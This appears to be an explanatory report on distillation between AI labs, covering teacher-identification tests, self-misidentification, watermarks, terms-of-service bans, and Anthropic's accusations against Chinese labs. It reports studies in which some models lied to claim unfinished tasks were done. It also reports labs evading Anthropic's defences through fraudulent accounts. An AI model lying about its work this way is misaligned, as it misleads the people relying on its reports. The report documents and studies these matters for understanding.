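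Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token, $R$ is the predecessor and $S$ is the suspected student. A high score means the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's text.

Suppose the student's loss is 0.90 on DeepSeek-R1's answers and 0.55 on Llama's. The loss on Llama's answers may be lower just because its text is easier to predict. If the predecessor's losses were 1.20 and 0.60, the scores (the predecessor's loss minus the student's) are 0.30 for R1 and 0.05 for Llama, which points to R1.

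For all 19 students that the researchers trained themselves, this method picked the right teacher from four candidates. The student's loss alone never identified the teacher when it was GPT-OSS or Qwen3-8B. The method also correctly picked R1 from ten candidates for seven released models known to have learned from it. In one set of tests, it identified the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 examples. But an unusual answer format can hide the teacher. When Llama was the teacher and wrote its training answers in a specialised template, the method identified it for only half of the students.

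Picking the best candidate assumes that one of the candidates is the teacher. To avoid this assumption, Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin, which they set using other students. This confirmed the teacher for 13 of their 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test made no false identifications if they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. Without such students, it wrongly identified a model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. An investigator who suspects a new teacher would also lack such students.

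Hidden reasoning makes identification even harder. When the researchers tested R1's students using only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method never identified R1. Users of closed models often see only a summary of the reasoning, so a lab that had somehow trained on the full traces could be hard to catch this way. The method did identify the right teacher for Llama's students, which had learned from plain answers, but the margin was large enough to confirm it for only one student in seven.

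The researchers also tried the method on models of unknown ancestry. Between its preview in November 2024 and its release in March 2025, Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved closest to DeepSeek-R1. R1 came out between the two versions, so Alibaba may have trained on its text. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the possible sources. R1 also seemed to share o1's habit of using unusual characters. But the researchers measured R1's change from an older, much smaller DeepSeek model rather than the one it was trained from, so some of that change may have come before R1's own training.

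OpenAI's GPT-OSS matched R1 and the QwQ preview best. This could mean that OpenAI learned from Chinese models, or that all three models were influenced by o1. The comparison is also poor because it used GPT-2 XL, a far older model, as GPT-OSS's predecessor. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

### Models that name the wrong maker

The most popular evidence of copying is a chatbot that names a rival when asked who made it. For *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

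American models sometimes identify themselves as Chinese ones. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and DeepSeek in reply to another. In another Chinese answer, a Claude model said it was Qwen, developed by Alibaba. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and those that named DeepSeek included models from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect. Nvidia's Nemotron models tend to call themselves Qwen or ChatGPT. This has an ordinary explanation, since Nvidia openly used Chinese models to train its latest ones.

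The best-known recent case is Kimi K3, which called itself Claude in four of ten runs on July 17, 2026, according to Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim's *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*. It had stopped by July 20, probably because Moonshot changed something on its servers. Earlier Kimi models also called themselves Claude. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in the 190-model survey, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time.

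In December 2026, Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, again with no system prompt (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026). The models could identify their family but not their version. Chat users seldom notice this because the interface supplies the model's name in a system prompt.

Another LessWrong post, *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, tested whether training on a rival's text can cause these mistakes. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several chatbots, removed anything that mentioned a model or a lab, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, Ai2's OLMo-3-32B base model called itself Claude in 52.8% of its replies to questions about its identity. After training on human-written answers, it did so in 2.8%.

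The researchers think the student learned to associate the style with Claude during pretraining. Its pretraining text included conversations with Claude, so once it learns to write like Claude, it predicts that the speaker is Claude. When they rewrote Sonnet's answers in the broken English of a cartoon caveman, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models they tested. Answers from the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo, perhaps because GPT-5.5 writes less like the ChatGPT in the pretraining text.

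These figures also suggest that the name Claude is much better evidence of training on a rival's answers than the name GPT. OLMo was about 19 times as likely to call itself Claude after training on Claude's answers as after training on answers written by people. It called itself GPT in 70.5% of replies after training on GPT-4o's answers and in 45.5% after training on people's, a ratio of only about 1.5. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may just have learned that assistants are usually called ChatGPT. The ratios come from one training run each on one model, and developers' later training can suppress or change the names. Outsiders also can't compare Kimi with a version trained without Claude's text.

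### Other explanations for a resemblance

Chatbot text is now all over the web, so a developer can train on it without querying a rival. OLMo-3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Such text probably also explains why Claude sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek in Chinese. The survey suggests that a model associates Chinese chatbot text with DeepSeek. A few such answers are weak evidence that Anthropic copied DeepSeek. Web text is a less convincing explanation for the older Kimi models, which consistently named Claude even though ChatGPT is much more common online.

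One reply is that Moonshot may have trained Kimi not to call itself ChatGPT, leaving Claude as the next most familiar name. Berczi and Kim cite a study by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3's hidden reasoning named OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic when it mentioned companies K3 shouldn't claim as its maker. Greenblatt also found that K3 could be led to give its name as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", a label for software developers that Claude models don't use for themselves. K3 could have learned the label from records of queries to Claude, but such labels also appear in ordinary programmers' code.

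Companies may also have used the same data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) recounts that when users questioned the origins of Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, the company blamed a common dataset that contained links to OpenAI's developer pages. In Sun's experiment with the ChatGPT dialogues, the Llama and Gemma models became hard to tell apart although neither had learned from the other. The same could happen to the models of two companies that bought examples from one vendor, especially if the vendor's staff used a chatbot to write the examples.

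Shared human raters could have a similar effect without any shared text. If two companies hire the same contractor, and its raters like lists and careful disclaimers, both companies' reward models will learn to score these highly. Both companies also want chatbots that are helpful, polite and hard to misuse, and they train them by similar methods.

Kimi K3's behaviour is partly consistent with this last explanation. In Berczi and Kim's tests, K3 was honest and cautious, much like both Claude and GPT-5.2. They then looked for habits that distinguish Claude from GPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of replies, K3 did so in 11%, and GPT-5.2 never did. K3 used long dashes in 95% of replies, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. These results seem to conflict with Desai and colleagues' finding that K3 passes for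 Claude, but that study used stories and articles, which show different habits, and Berczi and Kim chose their phrases by hand.

A wrong name can come from how a model was served, so it isn't reliable evidence until that has been checked. A system prompt can assign any identity, and companies that resell access to models sometimes add one without telling the customer. The 190-model survey screened for this by sending a one-word message and checking whether the bill included unexplained extra tokens. A reseller may also supply a different model from the one advertised. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that said it was Google's Gemma 4. Its one-word answers and its way of splitting text into tokens also matched Gemma, so the model had given its name correctly.

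Kimi models' outputs make it fairly likely that the models learned from a good deal of text in Claude's style. The outputs can't establish that Moonshot obtained that text from Anthropic. Anthropic's account records are supposed to show that. In July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that evidence for the distillation claims was lacking.

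### Convergence across companies

If companies' models are learning from one another, their answers should become more alike over time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models from 11 companies picked out in 120 web documents with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On its scale of agreement, the median pair of models scored 0.093 and readers scored 0.040. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, while two from 2026 scored 0.178.

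More copying would produce this trend, but so would more chatbot text on the web or models generally getting better at reading. The smallest models agreed with one another no more than people did, which gives some support to the last explanation.

Other studies compare the meaning of whole answers, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, and two answers from different models 0.750. Answers to the same question are bound to share a topic and a tone, which raises both scores. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that even answers expressing different ideas score about 0.70 to 0.72 if they respond to the same prompt. It concludes that an influential earlier paper found real convergence but overstated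 it by using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline.

Models can give similar answers to personality questionnaires without having similar values. Berczi and Kim tested models in five scenarios that rewarded lying, such as one in which an assistant could get a job by claiming to have finished a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 almost never lied. With no system prompt, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 lied in more than 60% of trials, Llama 3.3 in 74% and Gemma 3 in 87%. Yet GLM's questionnaire answers matched Claude's almost as closely as Kimi's did, so a study that relied on questionnaires would have missed the difference in behaviour.

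A model can also take on a rival's name without its opinions. In the experiment on self-identification, a large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies after training on Claude's answers. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it still said that the island was an inalienable part of China, while Claude called its status "complex and contested". But the training questions were about everyday topics, so Claude's answers may have contained little about its political views.

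None of these studies separates copying from common causes, because none compares models known to have learned from one another with similar models known not to have. A researcher could start with openly distilled models, such as R1's students, and test whether they agree with their teacher more than other models of the same age and size do. Questions with no best answer would be the most useful, because independently trained models have no reason to agree on them.

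### Watermarks that survive training

The strongest evidence that a student was trained on a teacher's text would be an arbitrary pattern that it could hardly have learned elsewhere. A watermark is meant to provide such a pattern. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the possible next tokens are split into two halves, and the teacher slightly favours one half. After "the label on the", for example, it might favour "bottle" over "packet". Readers don't notice this, but a student trained on enough of the text may learn some of the same preferences.

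The teacher's owner can then count how many tokens in the student's own writing fall in the favoured half. Without the watermark, about half of them should. If $G$ of $n$ tokens do, the number of standard deviations above chance is approximately

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens fall in the favoured half, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. So a bias of two percentage points, too small to notice in a single reply, can be detected reliably in a long enough text. This assumes that the tokens are roughly independent, so the owner should count a repeated phrase only once.

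Shared raters and similar training methods wouldn't reproduce a watermark made with a random key. But a student model could pick one up from web text, because customers post a chatbot's replies online and another company may collect them. The owner could give each large customer a different key, so that a watermark found in a student would suggest which customer's replies it was trained on.

Only the teacher's owner can add a watermark, and only before the copying happens. Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove it. Their own method needs no such preparation, but they don't know which model it would identify if one model wrote the text and another paraphrased it. For models that have already learned from unmarked text, the training data would be better evidence than anything the models write. For example, we know for certain that R1's students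 were trained on its outputs because DeepSeek said so publicly.

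## Where comparison ends and training begins

DeepSeek announced what it had trained R1's student models on, but companies seldom explain what they do with a rival's answers after comparing them with their own. Such comparisons are common in the industry, according to The Decoder. A company that has collected and rated a rival's answers can use them only in a report, train on them, or do something in between. Most big American developers' terms clearly forbid training a competing chatbot on their models' answers. Whether they also forbid the other uses depends on how broadly one reads words such as "develop" and "build".

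### What the terms forbid

A business that uses Claude accepts two sets of rules. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid it to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval, or to help anyone else do so. This version took effect on June 17, 2025, according to *Anthropic commercial terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader. It forbids customers to use outputs to train "an AI model" of any kind without prior authorisation, and it gives "model distillation" as an example. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* dates the current version to November 12, 2026. An earlier version already contained the ban but mentioned only "model scraping".

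OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 forbade business customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. OpenAI introduced a newer version on January 1, 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so the wording may have changed. Cornelißen reports in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) that OpenAI's general terms of use still included a similar ban in November.

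Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, forbid customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" (which include the Gemini API). They also forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying model. Google's general terms seem stricter. In July 2026, ConductAtlas summarised them as barring users from training third-party machine learning models on Google's AI output.

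DeepSeek took the opposite approach with its open-weight model R1. It released the weights in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and told users that they could distil the model to train others. Anyone can download and run the weights without becoming DeepSeek's customer, but its chat service and API have separate terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they differed a lot in how strict and specific they were.

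Anthropic and OpenAI give customers ownership of the outputs, and Google doesn't claim it, so the bans rest mainly on contract. This fits poorly with Bessent's complaint that distillers are taking "American IP". However, Anthropic transfers its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, so a distiller might not receive those rights. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had no such condition.

### What counts as competing

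Suppose a hotel chain has Claude mark 50,000 guest reviews as happy or unhappy, then trains a small classifier on the marks. The classifier doesn't compete with Claude in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists sentiment analysis as a permitted use, along with tools that summarise text or search it by meaning. But the same page forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is what the chain has done. It also begins by saying that customers need written permission to train AI models. The chain is probably safe, because Anthropic is unlikely to object to a use on its own list, but the chain can't be sure of that from the wording.

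OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was clearer about this case. It let customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they didn't sell or distribute the models. If the chain sold its classifier to other hotels, it would lose this exception and have to argue that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, which can also sort reviews.

A general chatbot is much easier to judge. Anthropic's help page lists general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended writing as forbidden uses, and such a model would also compete with OpenAI's and Google's products.

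### Whether a rival may run benchmarks

Google Cloud's *Service terms* allow a customer to benchmark Google's services, and to publish the results if it gives enough detail for others to repeat the tests and lets Google test the customer's products in return. The customer must run the tests itself, and it needs Google's written consent to test on behalf of a "hyperscale public cloud provider". This presumably means companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models.

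The rule applies to Gemini bought through Google Cloud. The additional terms for the Gemini API have no such clause. On the free tier, except in most of Europe, Google may use a customer's prompts and Gemini's replies to develop its own products, so a rival that tests Gemini under those terms is giving Google its test questions. Anthropic promises its business customers not to train on their data, and OpenAI promised the same in its May 2025 agreement unless the customer agreed.

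Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict some unfinished products to "evaluation and testing purposes" and forbid customers from showing the outputs to anyone else, though many models are exempt.

Neither Anthropic's Commercial Terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement mentions benchmarking. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, don't mention it either. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product could cover a rival that tests Claude to find out what its own model lacks. But Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI suggests that Anthropic doesn't read the ban that way.

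In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Anthropic bans OpenAI from using Claude for training* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's spokesperson said OpenAI's engineers had also used Claude's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's release, and called this a direct violation of the terms. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety work.

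Despite the headline, the complaint is about staff using Claude as a tool. If an OpenAI engineer has Claude fix a bug in a program that loads data, OpenAI has arguably used Claude to build a competing product. Yet GPT-5 wouldn't be trained on anything Claude wrote, and would have no obvious way to pick up its traits. A comparison that Anthropic permits could influence GPT-5 more, if OpenAI used the results to decide what to train. Anthropic's terms protect its business, but a rival that follows them can still end up with some of Claude's habits.

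The two companies had also agreed that summer to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in late August. Each could then see where its model behaved worse than the other's and train it to do better. Both had consented to the tests, so this episode is a poor guide to what either would tolerate from a rival that hadn't asked.

### From a published score to a copied answer

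Suppose again that company A is training a model and company B has a better one. The table lists what A might do with B's model, roughly in order of how much information could reach A's model. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saves during training.

| What A does | What reaches A's model | Limit on the information | How the terms appear to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes B's benchmark score | Nothing directly | 0 bits | Google Cloud allows it on conditions; Anthropic and OpenAI have no explicit rule |
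| Has people rate both models' answers for a report | Nothing directly, though staff learn where B is better | 0 bits | Probably the same as benchmarking |
| Keeps whichever of eight checkpoints wins most often against B | The choice of checkpoint | 3 bits | Unclear |
| Writes new training examples where B wins | The choice of topics, and whatever the writers take from B's answers | 1 bit per prompt, or far more if the writers read B's answers | Unclear, but a breach if they copy |
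| Trains a reward model on 100,000 comparisons, then uses it in training | The raters' verdicts on B's text | 100,000 bits from the verdicts | Probably a breach |
| Trains on B's grades, out of ten, for 100,000 answers | B's judgements | About 330,000 bits | Probably a breach |
| Trains on 100,000 of B's replies | B's text | About 50 million bits | A clear breach |

The limits come from a standard formula. Picking one of $n$ options conveys at most

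$$I = \log_2 n$$

bits. Choosing one of eight checkpoints therefore conveys at most 3 bits, choosing between two answers at most 1, and giving a grade out of ten about 3.3. The 100,000 verdicts in the table would fit in a file of 12.5 kilobytes. With text, each token conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that A's model gave it beforehand. If A's model gives each of B's tokens a probability of one half, a reply of 500 tokens conveys 500 bits, and 100,000 such replies convey 50 million.

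A small amount of information can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Magistrali and colleagues made a student model prefer cats using 30,000 preference labels, which together contained at most about 130,000 bits.

Choosing a checkpoint is more limited, because it can't give A's model anything that none of the eight checkpoints already has. Its effect depends on how much the checkpoints vary. Suppose their harm-avoidance scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the win rate against B. The highest of eight values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. So picking the checkpoint with the best win rate raises harm avoidance by about 0.5 × 1.42 × 3, or 2.1 points. By comparison, some of Tang and Yen's students ended up about 20 points apart after training on text from opposed teachers.

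But A can repeat the choice. If it trains eight new versions from each winner and does this ten times, it has passed on up to 30 bits and in effect picked one path out of about a billion. This amounts to a slow form of training, guided by the comparisons with B.

It is hard to say whether the terms forbid even a single choice of this kind. A hasn't trained on B's outputs, so a rule like the one in Anthropic's Usage Policy doesn't seem to apply. But A has used them to "develop" a competing model, the word in OpenAI's and Google's terms, in the sense that it might have released a different model without them. That reading would cover almost any benchmark, though, since companies run benchmarks to improve their products. Google also has a stricter rule for Gemini answers that draw on Google Search through the API, which says customers may not "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" the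 results. The additional terms have no such wording for Gemini's ordinary answers, which suggests that Google didn't mean to forbid every kind of learning from them.

When A writes new examples for the cases where B's model does better, how much it takes from B depends on how its staff write them. If they note only that A's model refused a harmless question, then write a helpful answer from scratch, they take very little from B. If they keep B's reply open while they write, they may produce a paraphrase, and Tang and Yen found that a teacher model's disposition can survive paraphrasing. Staff could use either method when a manager asks for "better answers where we lose".

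A reward model is easier to classify. A trains it on B's outputs, which Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids without permission. A might appeal to an exception like OpenAI's for in-house classifiers, since a reward model sorts good answers from bad and A would never sell it. But A would then use it to train a competing chatbot, which the exception doesn't cover.

A grade from B's model is also an output. Anthropic defines outputs as responses that its services generate to a customer's inputs, so even a reply of "7" counts. If A trains its model on B's grades, A is using B's outputs in training, even though its model picks up much less from them than it would from copying B's text. Using the grades only to rank finished models is a form of benchmarking.

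### Google's raters

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, citing internal correspondence, that contractors working for Google were comparing Gemini's answers with Claude's. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI* says they had up to 30 minutes per prompt to judge which answer was better on criteria such as truthfulness and completeness. At least one answer on Google's rating platform identified its author as Claude, made by Anthropic. The contractors noticed that Claude was stricter about safety. It refused one prompt, while Gemini's reply included nudity and bondage, which a contractor described as a "major security breach".

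Shira McNamara, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, confirmed that the company compares models' outputs as part of its evaluations but denied that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, wouldn't say whether it had permission to use Claude for these tests.

The denial clearly covers training on Claude's text, but it may not cover the uses in the middle of the table. Suppose Google's staff saw that Claude had refused that prompt and wrote examples that taught Gemini to refuse similar ones. They could truthfully say they hadn't trained Gemini on Claude's answers, yet the comparison would have made Gemini more like Claude. There is no public evidence that they did this, but it would be a natural response to such a rating.

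The 30 minutes allowed per prompt weakly suggests that the comparisons were meant for evaluation rather than training, because for training a reward model, having many judgments usually matters more than having careful ones. Google could still easily afford to collect training data this way. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time for a year.

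Google Cloud's own rule might forbid a rival from doing the same to Gemini. Under the rule, customers may run benchmarks themselves but not through a third party, and outside contractors could count as a third party.

### DeepSeek's grading tasks

Anthropic says that DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks with rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic could see the requests and the grades but not what DeepSeek did with them, so its description of the purpose is an inference. DeepSeek could also have used the grades to filter training examples, train its own reward model, or compare finished models.

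Live training looks unlikely given the number of exchanges. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 with DeepSeek, including those unrelated to grading. Lambert says a large reinforcement learning run involves tens of millions of attempts, so even if every exchange had graded one answer, Claude would have graded at most about 1.5% of the attempts in a run of ten million. That many grades would be enough to train or check a reward model. If each grade was a number out of ten, the grades would have conveyed at most about 500,000 bits, as much as 1,000 replies of 500 tokens on the assumptions above. The figures would be higher if DeepSeek put several answers in each request or kept Claude's written reasons for its grades.

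Anthropic's case against DeepSeek would stand without the grading, because DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces text to train on. It also had Claude replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's writing ability to give its own models a habit that Claude didn't have.

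The case also doesn't show how Anthropic would treat an ordinary customer who used Claude as a grader, because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. DeepSeek would have broken the rules even if it had only wanted a benchmark score.

### A customer's regression tests

On November 24, 2026, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company didn't train any models, and thought the cause might be its regression tests, which automatically check that a product still works after a change. The company ran them every time it altered its AI settings.

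This account is unconfirmed. Cornelißen points out that the poster didn't publish Anthropic's message or say anything more in the discussion, and that Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by November 26. Several readers suspected that someone had stolen the company's API key. In that case, Anthropic would attribute the thief's queries to the company, and its terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

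Still, the poster's explanation is plausible. Cornelißen notes that the terms don't forbid regression tests, but that such tests could look like distillation because they send many similar requests automatically and store the answers. In its February post, Anthropic lists "highly repetitive structures" and a massive volume of requests in a few areas as typical signs of distillation. Its example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company testing its product from one account wouldn't show that coordination between accounts.

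A wrongly accused customer would be in a weak position. Anthropic may suspend anyone whom it "reasonably believes" to be breaking these rules, and customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify how they use Claude. A company can't easily prove that it hasn't trained a model, so its best defence is to show what it did with the answers. Cornelißen recommends separate API keys for products, tests and benchmarks; logs of how much each process uses Claude and why; and a dated history of the test program's code.

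### Keeping evaluation out of training

Company A would find this harder, because it does train models and would have to show that B's answers hadn't reached them. It could reserve one API key for evaluation and store B's answers where its training programs couldn't read them. It could also search every new training set for long runs of words from the stored answers. This search would catch copied text but miss paraphrases, verdicts and grades. A would have to record where every label in its reward models' data came from to catch the verdicts and grades.

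Evaluation staff could also report only totals. A win rate rounded to the nearest percentage point has 101 possible values, so it conveys less than 7 bits, while a file of 1,000 verdicts can convey up to 1,000 bits. But a total is much less useful. It might show that A's model loses most comparisons about health without showing that it refuses harmless questions about forms. Someone has to read the answers to learn that, and they can't forget what they have read when they next write a rubric. A company that wants to improve its model also has little reason to keep its evaluators and trainers from talking to each other. A more realistic rule would keep B's text and the individual verdicts out of automated training, and require staff to record any decision they base on a comparison.

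B could check some of this from its own records. A regression test repeats the same prompts, while a distiller has good reason to vary them, because a new answer to an old question usually teaches a student less than an answer to a new one. Grading for live reinforcement learning would probably look different from a benchmark too, with several answers to each prompt and answers that change as A's model learns. But A could save the grades from a genuine benchmark and train on them a month later, and B's records wouldn't show it. The Commercial Terms let Anthropic ask a customer for information, but they don't mention a right to inspect the customer's training data.

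Researchers who had only A's finished model would learn less. If A had used B's model only to choose a checkpoint, Rawat and colleagues' method of identifying a teacher would probably find nothing. All eight checkpoints came from A's own training, and A could have picked the same one for another reason.

An independent auditor inside A could do more by running the search for copied text, tracing the labels in the reward models' data, and comparing A's evaluation logs with B's count of the queries it had answered for A. If B had answered 500,000 queries and A had logged 50,000, A would have to explain the other 450,000. But neither company's count would include queries that A had bought from a reseller under another name.

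## Whether the bans can be enforced, and at what cost

To enforce its ban, a developer has to notice the distillation, work out who is responsible and stop them. Anthropic made three rounds of accusations in 2026, and in October it announced defences that it says have cut what distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

### Three rounds of accusations

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and a reply. In June, it told US lawmakers in a letter that people affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic counted each time.

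| Lab | February post | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
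| SenseTime | – | – | No count |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5, an average of about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba's use would then have more than tripled after the period Anthropic complained about. If the June count wasn't complete, Anthropic had missed a lot of traffic when it wrote to the lawmakers. Either way, Anthropic's defences weren't working well that summer.

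The new figure for DeepSeek matters because Nathan Lambert had dismissed the February one as too small to make a difference. The new figure is 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about 80 times as many, though not all of them were necessarily used for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

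If this is true, it also weakens some of the evidence from Kimi K3's behaviour, because the answers in which K3 called itself Claude might have come from Claude. Researchers can rule this out by running K3's published weights on their own computers.

Anthropic also describes labs using Claude as a judge. Zhipu had Claude grade models' outputs and filter training data. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from another American lab's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. A student model trained this way would learn from text written by one company's model and selected using another's.

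*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), a column for the legal site Lawfare, reports that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, accused Chinese firms in February of harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. OpenAI's memo to Congress that month focused on DeepSeek. Google also published a report on attempts to distil its models.

### What outsiders can check

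Anthropic said in February that it had identified the labs from their network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

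The links to named staff are the most convincing evidence here. Switching quickly to a new model is weaker evidence, since any keen customer might do it. Anthropic can also know who sent a request without knowing what they did with the reply.

The September report makes stronger claims about that, including that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic may have good grounds, because it says some labs also used Claude as a programming assistant for the same work. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Such conversations would be much better evidence than account details, because an engineer who asks Claude to fix a training script has to show it the script. But they contain private data, and Anthropic has published only descriptions of them.

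Outsiders therefore have only the students' outputs, which are rarely enough to tell copying from other causes, and the statements of other organisations. The joint advisory from three US security agencies in September supports Anthropic, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American labs. An auditor could compare the accused labs' training data with Anthropic's logs, but only if those labs agreed.

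### Denials and an admission

Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that it didn't in September either. On July 20, Сизов's *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that the accused companies had yet to respond. Moonshot denies distilling American models.

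China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation against Moonshot in July but also argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to a summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September it called the American agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The denials are compatible with the argument that distillation is common practice, but that argument would be a defence even if the denials were false. Neither addresses Anthropic's claims about particular accounts and researchers.

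Beijing has also accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Nvidia does this openly. But the makers of some Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, expressly allow it, so training on those models' outputs doesn't break the developers' terms.

The clearest admission came from Elon Musk, who said in court on April 30, 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound, a British technology site, cites Reuters for his later remark that using other AIs to "validate your AI" is standard practice. Validation could just mean benchmarking, but the lawyer had asked about distillation, so the reports of an admission are accurate. His answer doesn't establish how much distillation xAI did or which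 of its models it trained this way. Musk's testimony is better evidence than a rival's accusation because it went against his own company's interest.

### The October defences

Anthropic says distillers mostly want Claude's reasoning. The fullest account of its October announcement is 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Students trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

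That is 402 problems solved against 359. The difference is about three times the standard error for two tests of this size, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain it. But the comparison measures only what the full traces add to the summaries, and a student could still learn a lot from the summaries alone. A model that solves 71.8% of the problems is useful to a company that wants a coding agent.

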